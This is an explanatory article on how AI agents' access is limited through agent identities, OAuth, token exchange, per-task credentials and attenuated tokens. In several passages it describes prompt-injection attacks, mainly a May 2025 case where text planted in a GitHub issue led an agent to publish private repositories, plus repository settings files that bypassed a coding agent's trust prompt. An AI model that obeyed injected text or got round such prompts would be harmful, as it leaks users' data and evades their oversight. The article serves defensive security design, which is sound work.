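# Agent identity, capability manifests, governed tool connections and per-task credentials: how AI agents are built with limited access

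## How an AI agent comes to hold access, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries out that action with tools. A tool is any function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a command on a developer's machine. Most tools need a credential, a secret or signed token that a service accepts as proof of permission, so someone has to give the agent some access before it can do useful work. How much access they give, and for how long, largely determines how much harm the agent can do when something goes wrong.

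Builders have four main ways to limit an agent's access: giving the agent its own identity, listing in a manifest what each component is allowed to access, controlling the connection to each tool, and issuing credentials that expire when the task ends. Most of the specifications for these methods are drafts or voluntary guidance from 2025 and 2026, but the problems they address and most of the vocabulary are much older.

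### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so other software has to do the acting. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, describes a cycle of this kind:

1. A request arrives, and the agent's software puts it into a prompt for the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a directory and report the output.
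3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software executes it.
4. The software appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and so on until a final answer comes back.

Anthropic documents the same loop for developers who build on its Claude models. The model cannot run a developer's code, so every call to one of the developer's own tools goes to their application, which sends back the result.

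The permissions therefore belong to the software around the model, not to the model. That software will carry out any call the model returns unless something stops it. The output of each call is also added to the same prompt as the user's instructions, no matter who wrote that output.

Step 3 is the natural place to stop a bad call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool invocation as any request, arrived at through a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or otherwise act. They argue for deciding whether to allow each invocation, instead of granting one broad permission at the start. A policy enforcement point, a component outside the model, enforces the decision by receiving each proposed call and allowing or refusing it. There are many tools to cover. Surapani and colleagues cite a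 count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol many agents use to connect to outside tools and data.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of an ordinary office task that involves several separate access decisions. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed, and send the approved version to one named recipient. To read the records, the assistant needs access to their source. To have the draft reviewed by a second agent, it needs authority to share the draft with another principal (a person, organisation or program whose authority stands behind an action). Sending the report releases information outside the organisation. The assistant must also decide whether to process the records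 locally or use a hosted service, which would receive a copy of the inputs, and the user never mentioned this choice. Permission for one of these steps does not carry over to the next, and Zhou and Zhang point out that the right to open a document need not include the right to transmit it.

### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

When the assistant asks the records store for a file, the store has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may have the file (authorization). Systems can easily get only one of these right. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for the particular action it is about to take on a user's behalf.

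Many online services use OAuth to authorize outside software. Its version 2.0 dates from October 2012. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) revises it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The revision was at draft 16 on 3 September 2026 and is still in progress, but MCP's authorization rules already follow it.

OAuth exists so that users do not have to give applications their passwords. An application given a password has to store it, and gets full access to the account with no time limit. The owner cannot cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A breach of any one application exposes everything the password protects.

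Hardt and colleagues separate four roles instead. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, often the user. The client is the application that requests access. The authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data. In the report example, the employee with rights to the records would be the resource owner, the assistant the client, the company's sign-in system the authorization server, and the records store the resource server.

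The client first requests authorization from the owner, preferably through the authorization server, and receives a grant that represents the owner's approval. It presents this grant to the authorization server and authenticates itself. The server checks both and issues an access token, which the client sends to the resource server. The resource server validates the token and returns the data, and the client never receives the owner's password.

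An access token has a scope, a set of named limits on what it allows, such as reading records without changing them. The authorization server may grant a narrower scope than the client asked for, and the resource server has to enforce the scope granted. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scope values, so the assistant can get a token limited to the approved records only if the records store offers a scope that narrow.

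By default the token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A sender-constrained token works only if the client also proves that it holds a secret, typically a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens but do not require them.

### Least privilege, access lists and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they noted that the rule also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Another is complete mediation, which requires the system to check authority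 for every access to every object. They warned that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it whenever someone's authority changes. They did not regard the principles as absolute rules, but suggested treating a violation as a sign of possible trouble.

They also described two ways for a guard to decide whom to admit. The guard can check a list, as a shop clerk does when looking up credit customers and asking for a driver's licence, or accept a ticket, as a lock accepts any matching key. In computing, the list is an access control list, which is attached to an object and names the principals who may use it. The ticket is a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and proves the right to use it. Computer scientists had proposed capabilities by 1966, as a list attached to each computation. Each entry pointed to one object and specified what the computation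 could do with it.

A guard with a list knows whose program is requesting access but has to search the list each time. A guard who takes tickets only has to check that the ticket matches, but doesn't know how the visitor got it, which makes it harder to tell afterwards who was responsible. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems combine the two, with a guard at the front who checks a list and issues temporary tickets for the guards further in. OAuth works in much the same way, with the authorization server as the front guard and access tokens as the tickets.

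The best-known argument for capabilities is a story that Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. By his account, it happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

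Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence.

In his view, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without the right to write to the billing file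 could not supply a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later treated the subject formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They proved that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, and defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

### Broad credentials and prompt injection

Few agents start with a single-purpose token. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as the key for logging in to remote machines, a personal access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud profile or a token for publishing packages. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys, the long-lived secrets that identify an account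 to a service, in unencrypted environment variables. Some users paste keys into the chat, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats as more serious than poor security practice. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents over MCP. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

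Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes two common shortcuts for giving an agent access. One is to run the agent inside its user's session. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, however narrow its task, and nobody can tell its actions from the user's in the logs. The other is to use a shared service account. This separates the agent from the user, but such accounts typically have no expiry date and no owner, so no particular person is responsible for what the agent does with one.

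An agent can hold much more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of personal access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, in that repository.

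The surplus matters more because agents also read web pages, emails and bug reports, and the model may follow text in that material as if it were an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection. In May 2025 security researchers demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through MCP. They placed instructions in an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The agent read the issue, then read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. Ganesan attributes the failure to one broad token that covered every repository the user could access.

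Nobody had to steal that token, but credentials can also be stolen without misleading a model. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, in part by running AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Sender-constrained tokens would have been of little use to those thieves unless they also obtained the matching keys. Such tokens would not have protected the GitHub user, because the user's own agent was the rightful holder.

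Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. This closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but his remedy only partly carries over. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using. An agent with a separate capability for each purpose does, but a model still chooses which capability to use, and injected text can influence that choice. The remedy still helps because the model has fewer capabilities to choose from. If the report assistant can reach the approved records but not the payroll, it cannot send anyone the payroll, whatever the model requests. It can still send the right person a false report, which is misuse within valid permissions.

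The material an agent is working on can switch off safeguards that run inside the agent. Ganesan describes attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026 in which settings files in a repository bypassed one such safeguard, the prompt that asks a user whether to trust the repository. A policy enforcement point does not have this weakness if it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot alter.

### Limits set in advance and decisions made at run time

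Each of the four mechanisms removes a different part of an agent's excess access. Giving an agent its own identity, often a workload identity (a verifiable identity for a running program), limits it to the access it has been granted, rather than everything its user can do. A capability manifest limits which files, networks and services a component may reach, if the system running the component enforces it. ("Capability" is used more loosely here than in Hardy's article, since a manifest only lists permissions and holding a copy of it grants no access.) A governed tool connection limits which of the agent's requests reach a tool, and keeps a log of them. A per-task credential limits access to one job and roughly the time it takes.

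Builders can settle much of this before the agent runs. For the report assistant, they can grant only read access to the approved records and leave out any tool for deleting or editing them. Other things can only be checked while the agent is working. The second agent may have approved this version of the draft or an earlier one. While a message was waiting in a queue, the recipient's contact details may have changed, or somebody may have withdrawn an approval. Limiting the assistant's access does not catch these problems, so the system also has to check the facts at the moment of sending.

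In the OAuth scheme that Hardt and colleagues describe, the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This saves work, but the token stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it, regardless of what the agent has read in the meantime. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of relying on remembered authorization results in this way. Short token lifetimes limit how long an outdated decision can apply. A policy enforcement point that checks every call can limit this further, but it needs rules that fit calls nobody foresaw.

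Where those rules should come from is an open question. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in which it asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Parkinson and colleagues show the difficulty with the GitHub case. A token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Zhou and Zhang trace the problem to the agent's plan, which is often incomplete when the user delegates authority because the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after it has intermediate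 results. The first grant therefore has to cover access the agent might turn out to need, and an injected instruction can use that extra access.

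## Giving each agent an identity of its own

A records store can apply a special rule to the report assistant only if it can distinguish the assistant's requests from everyone else's. It can't do that when an agent runs inside its user's session or on a shared service account, because the agent's requests look like those of the user or of every other program on the account. To limit one agent, or shut it off without disturbing anyone else, an administrator first has to give it its own identity.

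### The parts of an agent identity

A scoped agent identity consists of a unique identifier, a credential that proves control of the identifier, and a policy for that identity. For the report assistant, these might be an address-like string, a certificate with a matching private key, and a rule at the records store that lets the assistant read only the approved records. The identifier is not secret, so anyone can copy it into a request. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), tells services to treat an identifier as authenticated only when it comes from a credential they have verified cryptographically. Without a policy, even a verified identity does not limit access, because the store can identify the agent but has no rule to apply.

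Other labels do not reliably identify an agent. A display name such as "Support Triage Agent" helps people find an agent, but two agents can share the same name, and their owners can change it. The model's name is even less specific, since agents with different instructions, tools and owners can run on the same model.

A service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, is a poor fit for an agent even when no other agent uses it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that such accounts suit long-lived programs like payroll systems. An agent may need access for only a few minutes, but the account's key can remain usable in memory, logs or settings long after the work is over.

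A user's login identifies the user rather than the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, considers an OAuth client ID insufficient too. Under the registration method that MCP adopted, any client could register itself and receive an ID without being linked to a developer or organisation that could answer for it.

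### The Agent Identity Management System

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model that builds agent identities from standards companies already use for other software. The paper is an informational IETF draft, still in progress, and version 03 is dated 6 July 2026. Its six authors work at six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that they wrote it because people kept inventing new token formats for agents, although existing standards already covered most of what agents needed and only a guide to fitting them together was missing.

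AIMS treats an agent as a workload, meaning software that runs for a specific purpose. Each agent gets exactly one identifier in a format from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group. The identifier can come from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used scheme. Rosomakho and Salowey give the example `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/ns/prod-01/sa/foo-service`. Here `prod.trust.domain` is the trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls, and the path after it identifies the workload within that domain. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it.

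The credential ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, describe two parts: a signed certificate or token, which contains the identity and a public key, and the matching private key, which stays secret. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a Huawei draft from February 2026, set out one way to issue such a credential:

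1. The agent sends its public key to a local proxy, with a signature that shows it controls the private key.
2. The proxy collects evidence about the agent's condition from the operating system and hardware, and forwards it with the request to an identity server.
3. The server checks the evidence and issues the credential.
4. The proxy passes the credential to the agent.

When the assistant later asks the records store for a file, it signs part of the exchange with the private key, and the store checks the signature against the public key in the credential. Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The assistant can sign while the two sides set up an encrypted connection, but if a proxy ends that connection and opens another, the assistant's proof doesn't reach the store. It can instead sign a short-lived token for each request. The token names the intended recipient and passes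 through the proxy. Either way, somebody who copies the credential but not the private key can't pose as the assistant. SPIFFE's JWT-SVID, a format that the draft also accepts, lacks this protection because it is a bearer credential, which anyone holding it can use.

Kasselman and colleagues use the term "posture assessment" for the check on an agent's software and environment before a credential is issued. The check might test whether the software is unaltered, trace where its components came from, or obtain evidence from security hardware. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier goes into it and how long it lasts. They do not prescribe any particular check, and they count an operator's own assertion as a possible signal. Two organisations that both follow AIMS may therefore have very different grounds for trusting their agents.

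The credentials are short-lived, so the system renews them automatically before they expire and can repeat the assessment each time. If someone has altered the agent's software in a way the assessment checks for, the agent loses its access at the next renewal, even if no administrator has noticed the change.

Static API keys have none of these properties, and Kasselman and colleagues call them an antipattern, meaning a common practice to avoid. An API key is long-lived and hard to replace, works for anyone who has a copy, and does not identify the program using it. If the report assistant and the reviewing agent share a key and it leaks, nobody can tell from the key alone whether a request came from one of the agents or from the thief. Some older services accept only static keys, so AIMS lets an agent exchange its main credential for one that works with them. Lombardo reports that OpenAI,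 Anthropic and the data company Snowflake already let customers' workloads authenticate with credentials from their own environment instead of a static key.

AIMS is easiest to apply to agents that a company builds and runs itself. In a June 2026 review of an earlier version, Yaron Sheffer observed that a company renting an agent from a vendor may have little ability to inspect it, give it credentials or control when its identity ends (quoted in a mailing-list reply, Bu 2026). South has a similar reservation about SPIFFE, which relies on control of the infrastructure where the workload runs, because an outside organisation usually can't see that infrastructure.

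Some people in the working group also dispute the draft's premise. At the group's July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF notes, one participant objected that the draft conflates definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. Several others supported the work, and the chair planned a call for the group to adopt it.

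### The Workload Authorization Grant

A vendor's platform may host many agents for a single customer, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to this situation. Version 00, from August 2026, is an early, exploratory draft by an individual engineer at Anthropic. Carleton states that it does not describe a shipped or committed design or represent the company's position. Several sections, including the one on security, are placeholders.

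The employee who creates an agent on such a platform is usually not authorized to issue credentials for the services the agent will use. According to Carleton, all of the customer's agents share one credential in practice, so the services cannot tell which agent did what.

Under the proposal, the platform signs a short statement about the agent that needs access. The agent presents the statement to the authorization server, which returns an ordinary OAuth access token. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, and leaves access on behalf of a user to other specifications. Its example is a support agent that belongs to a fictional customer called Acme:

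| Claim in the statement | Example value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `acme.agents.platform.example` | Names the issuer that the platform runs for this customer |
| `sub` | `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e` | Identifies the agent |
| `aud` | `as.saas.example` | Names the authorization server that should accept the statement |
| `iat` and `exp` | 1785271680 and 1785271980 | Give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, five minutes apart |
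| `jti` | `7d0f5a2b-93c8-4f0e-9c33-1b6a0e6d5f10` | Identifies this one statement |
| `name` | Support Triage Agent | Gives people a readable name |
| `namespace`, `groups`, `roles` | `acme/support`, `support-eng`, `responder` | Describe the agent, so that a service can map these properties to permissions |
| `ctx` | `channel:C0123456789` | Names the setting in which the agent works |

Acme's administrator sets up the service once, recording Acme's issuer at the authorization server and deciding which permissions go with which properties. For example, an agent with the role `responder` might get permission to answer support tickets. The administrator doesn't need to copy any keys, because the server can fetch the issuer's public keys from the platform.

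From then on, employees can create agents without anyone registering them at the service. The server has no record of an agent until the agent presents a statement. If the issuer is on the server's list and the signature is valid, the server has to accept the new identifier. Accepting it establishes only who the agent is, and the administrator's rules still determine what the agent can do.

Carleton makes the identifiers opaque, so `7f3d9a2e` means nothing outside the platform, and forbids services from basing access decisions on patterns in them. If identifiers were descriptive, an administrator might give every agent with "support" in its identifier access to customer tickets, and anyone able to choose an agent's identifier could then get that access. Renaming an agent does not change its identifier. The platform never reassigns an old identifier, so a new agent cannot inherit permissions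 that somebody forgot to remove.

Each customer has a separate issuer for a similar reason. If Acme shared an issuer with the platform's other customers, every authorization server would have to check additional claims in each statement to tell the companies apart, and a server that skipped this step could let in another company's agent. With separate issuers, a server can tell the companies apart by checking the issuer against its list of accepted issuers.

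The proposal lacks some of the protection that AIMS offers. The agent has no key of its own, so anyone who has its statement can use it until it expires. Carleton lists proof of possession, which would require the presenter to hold a key, as future work. The services also depend heavily on the platform. An attacker who could sign as Acme's issuer could invent an agent with any role, and the servers would accept it.

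### What counts as one agent

Both drafts leave open how much software one identifier should cover. Salowey and colleagues distinguish a workload, a logical entity, from a workload instance, one running copy of it. Each trust domain decides which of the two its identifiers name. An identifier can also name specific code. Rosomakho and Salowey give an example that includes a hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Silverlock defines an agent more narrowly, as one run of one task. If the same software runs again tomorrow, that run is a new agent, and the software that persists between runs is an "agent service".

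Suppose the company runs two copies of the report assistant, and one sends out a report with false figures. If the identity belongs to the deployment, both copies share it. The company then needs only one policy, but it cannot tell from the records store's log which copy was at fault, and suspending the identity stops both. Giving each copy its own identity avoids both problems. This matters more for agents than for most software, because two copies with identical code may have read different documents, and only one copy may have read an injected instruction.

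Giving each instance its own identity also has drawbacks. The company needs a way to give both copies the same permissions, such as the groups and roles in Carleton's draft, because Rosomakho and Salowey advise against treating identifiers that begin the same way as equivalent unless a policy explicitly provides for it. Instance names can also reveal a company's internal structure to outsiders. Salowey and colleagues suggest that a gateway replace them with the name of the overall service, which leaves the copies distinguishable only in the company's own logs.

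A harder case arises when the company moves the assistant to another model or rewrites its prompt. The assistant keeps its name and permissions but may behave quite differently from the one the company tested. If the identifier included a hash of the assistant's code, every code change would create a new identity, and somebody would have to grant its permissions again. The hash would also miss changes outside the code, such as an update to a model that another company hosts. South would instead add the model, its provider and its version to the identity as metadata, so that services can take them into account. Neither Kasselman and colleagues nor Carleton specifies whether a new model or prompt makes a new agent. Keeping the identifier and recording the version with every action preserves the agent's history, but a service that doesn't check the version will treat the agent as it did before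 the change.

The assistant might also start a sub-agent for a single tool call, for example to extract the figures from one file. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that when sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, every request appears to the service to come from that agent. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key, and another replied that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing.

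A sub-agent can be given its own credential even for very short work, since Salowey and colleagues expect some workload instances to exist for only a fraction of a second. A separate credential is most useful if the sub-agent has fewer permissions than its parent and runs where it cannot access the parent's credentials. If the sub-agent shares the parent's process and tools, a separate credential adds little beyond a clearer log. In Silverlock's scheme, work under the same limits and for the same task counts as part of one run, so this kind of sub-agent would not be a separate agent.

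Limiting access is harder still when one agent serves many users. Silverlock imagines an agent in a workspace shared by Alice and Bob, where only Alice may see revenue data. The agent summarizes a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks about the discussion. The agent has the same identity in both conversations, so its identity doesn't determine what Bob may hear. A separate identity for each run would help only if the runs also had separate memories and stored answers. Silverlock does not think anyone can yet build a complete solution, and suggests either isolating each person's work or restricting the agent to what everyone present may see. Both make a shared agent less useful. Ni and Liu propose a credential that names both the agent and its owner, so that a campus network could give Alice's agent the access due to her department. That works for an agent with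 one owner, but a shared agent would still need to keep Alice's information separate from Bob's.

A company can use more than one of these levels at once. In Silverlock's design, the agent service has a lasting identity, and at the start of each run an identity broker exchanges it for a credential that names the agent, the principal it acts for and the task. Administrators write one policy for each kind of task, so thousands of runs do not require thousands of policies. A lasting identity for the deployment, with the instance, version and task recorded alongside it, seems most practical for most companies. If every run had only its own identity, it would be hard to see that the same assistant had repeated a mistake on ten different days.

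### Attribution, separate policy and separate shutdown

When each agent has its own identity, an investigator can tell whether the report assistant, the reviewing agent or the employee opened a particular file. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include the agent's authenticated identifier, the user it acted for (if any), the resource, the requested action, the decision and any risk assessment that influenced it. These records are useful later only if people can still find out what an old identifier referred to. In a review that Bu quotes, Sheffer asked how long organisations should keep the identifiers of retired agents, and in what registry. The July version of AIMS describes how to issue and renew credentials, but still has no separate phase for retiring an agent.

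Separate identities also let the company set a different policy for each agent. For instance, it can allow the reviewing agent to read drafts but not send mail, while the assistant keeps its permission to send.

The company can also shut down one agent without interrupting its user or the other agents, although the agent may keep its access for a while. In Carleton's proposal, the platform retires an agent when it stops signing statements for it. Statements already issued, and any access tokens obtained with them, still work until they expire. If a statement lasts five minutes, as in the example, and an access token lasts an hour, the agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. South argues for formally deleting the agent from every connected system using SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across services. Work to extend SCIM to agents was still experimental when South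 wrote.

An identity proves which agent acted, but not that the agent's instructions or judgement were sound. In the GitHub attack of May 2025, a separate identity could have shown investigators that the agent, not its user, had published the private files. But with the same broad access, the agent would still have authenticated correctly at every step. It would probably also have passed a posture assessment, since the attack did not require any change to its software.

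## Acting for a user and passing authority to other agents

When the report assistant opens a file, the records store can verify the assistant's identity, but the request usually started with an employee who has their own permissions. The store's access rules must specify whether to apply the assistant's permissions, the employee's, or both. The same problem arises when the assistant passes its draft to the reviewing agent, which works for the employee only indirectly.

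### Own authority, impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), published as RFC 8693 and an IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020, distinguishes acting on one's own behalf from impersonation and delegation. When a program impersonates a user, the service can't tell the two apart. A delegate keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is using someone else's rights.

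Suppose an employee called Dana asks for the report, and the assistant opens a file named `q3-sales`. Depending on how the assistant acts, the store's log could show that one action in three ways:

| How the assistant acts | Log entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| On its own authority | `report-assistant` read `q3-sales` | The assistant opened the file, for an unknown person or for nobody |
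| Impersonating Dana | `dana@example.com` read `q3-sales` | Dana appears to have opened the file herself |
| As Dana's delegate | `report-assistant` read `q3-sales` for `dana@example.com` | The assistant opened the file on Dana's authority |

An agent can reasonably act on its own authority when no particular user requested the work, such as a nightly check for missing records. This is dangerous when the agent serves people with different rights. If an assistant can read the payroll file under its own identity but Dana, one of its users, can't, she can get the file by asking the assistant, because the store checks only the assistant's authorization. An agent misused in this way is called a confused deputy.

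Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be limited to a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. The main drawback of impersonation is that the log doesn't record whether the user or the agent acted, which is also true when an agent runs inside its user's session. If an injected instruction made the assistant open the file, Dana could not show from the log that she hadn't done it.

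With delegation, the service can consider both the agent's permissions and the user's. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both identifiers when deciding on access. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) describes the identity company's own product, which limits an agent to permissions that both it and the user hold. Under that rule, the assistant can't show Dana the payroll. It also can't use Dana's right to approve invoices unless it has that right too.

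To act for Dana under AIMS, the assistant uses the ordinary OAuth flow, in which Dana approves the access and the assistant authenticates with its own credential. When the assistant acts on its own behalf, it only needs to authenticate.

### Token exchange and actor claims

The assistant's token may be unsuitable for the next service or agent. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another at the authorization server. The request must include a subject token, which represents the person or program on whose behalf the new token will be used. It can also include an actor token, which represents whoever will use the new token, and it can name the target service and the scope wanted. Without an actor token, the new token can only allow impersonation. If the request includes one, the server still decides whether to name both parties in the new token.

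After such an exchange, the reviewing agent might hold a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://drafts.example.com",
  "exp": 1785271980,
  "scope": "draft.read draft.comment",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reviewing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "report-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject claim, `sub`, names Dana, whose authority the agents are using. The outer actor claim, `act`, names the reviewing agent, which is acting now. The `act` inside it names the assistant, which acted earlier. Each further handover would add a new outer layer, leaving the earliest actor innermost.

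This chain records the current and earlier actors, but Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding on access. They call earlier actors "informational only". If the company stops trusting the assistant, the drafts service therefore has no basis in the standard for refusing the reviewing agent's token. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange instead. To help it decide, it can check a `may_act` claim in Dana's own token, which names who is allowed to act for her.

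An exchange also creates no firm link between the old token and the new one, so unless the company builds something extra, revoking the assistant's token leaves the reviewing agent's token working until it expires.

### The Identity Assertion grant

Suppose the reviewing agent needs a style checker that another company runs. That company has its own authorization server, which has no reason to accept a token from Dana's employer. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant handles this case by relying on a sign-in provider that both sides trust:

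1. Dana signs in, and the provider issues an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent sends this assertion to the provider and requests a grant for the style checker.
3. The provider checks its policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to the style checker's authorization server and receives an access token.

Dana doesn't have to sign in again at the style checker. According to Kasselman and colleagues, companies typically use the grant to connect the online services their employees share. Two organisations that don't share a sign-in provider need a more general specification for chaining authorization across domains, which works without an identity assertion.

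Okta follows one request through a fictional company called Streamward. A user types a question into a chat application, an orchestrating agent passes it to a knowledge agent, and the knowledge agent queries a database. At each handover, the software obtains a short-lived, single-use grant and exchanges it for an access token. The token that reaches the database is read-only. It names the user as the subject and lists the knowledge agent, the orchestrating agent and the chat application as nested actors. Without these exchanges, the database log would show only a service account, not the user or the agent.

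The example is a vendor's illustration in which Okta runs both the sign-in provider and the authorization servers, so it can't show that servers from different vendors would read the chain in the same way. It also identifies the user as `00u1rsjejbueuQNhB1d7` in the grants but `demouser@streamward.com` in the access tokens, so an investigator would have to match the two. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026), an individual draft, notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one.

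### Delegation that the user signs or limits

In all these exchanges, an authorization server certifies the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation instead, so that an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed.

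One design for letting an agent act for a user has three tokens. The sign-in provider issues an ordinary ID token for the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both, for example by including a hash of each. The delegation token lists the agent's permissions and when they expire, and it can summarize the agent's goal. A service that trusts the sign-in provider can check that the three tokens belong together.

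South and colleagues use the example of a medical portal to illustrate the use of the agent-ID token. An agent that can only process text logs in with a physician's basic credentials, and the portal gives it every record, including a video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits through the token, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

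The proposal leaves practical work to others, such as supplying Dana with a signing key and protecting it, because an ordinary sign-in does not provide one. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier designs for agent identity and delegation as largely theoretical, and they built and tested their own.

SAGA controls which agents may contact each other. Each user registers their agents with a central service called the Provider and writes a contact policy for each one. To contact another user's agent, an agent first sends a request to the Provider. If the receiving agent's policy permits contact, the Provider sends back that agent's address and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues an access token encrypted with that secret. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The agents communicate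 directly until either limit is reached, after which the first agent must request another key from the Provider.

Users can limit contact between agents by choosing how many keys to register and how long tokens last. Longer-lived tokens require fewer requests to the Provider, but they give a compromised agent more time to use them. Syros and colleagues tested the system on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing together, and found little added delay and no loss in task performance. The design assumes that the Provider follows the rules. Its limits control how often one agent may contact another, but not what it may ask for.

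### Attenuation with macaroons and Biscuit tokens

The reviewing agent needs to read and comment on the draft, but not to send it. With token exchange, the assistant can request a narrower token from the authorization server. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the assistant narrow its own token without contacting anyone.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the secret or work backwards from the code to the secret. In simplified form, the drafts service uses a secret key K to give the assistant a token for draft 14:

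s₀ = HMAC(K, "draft 14: read, comment, send")

The assistant adds a condition and computes a new code, using the old one as the secret:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read or comment only")

The delegating agent passes both texts and s₁ to the reviewing agent, and keeps s₀ to itself. When the reviewing agent presents the token, the service starts from K, recomputes s₀ and then s₁, and compares the result with the code it received. It also checks that the request meets every condition in the token, so a request to send the draft fails.

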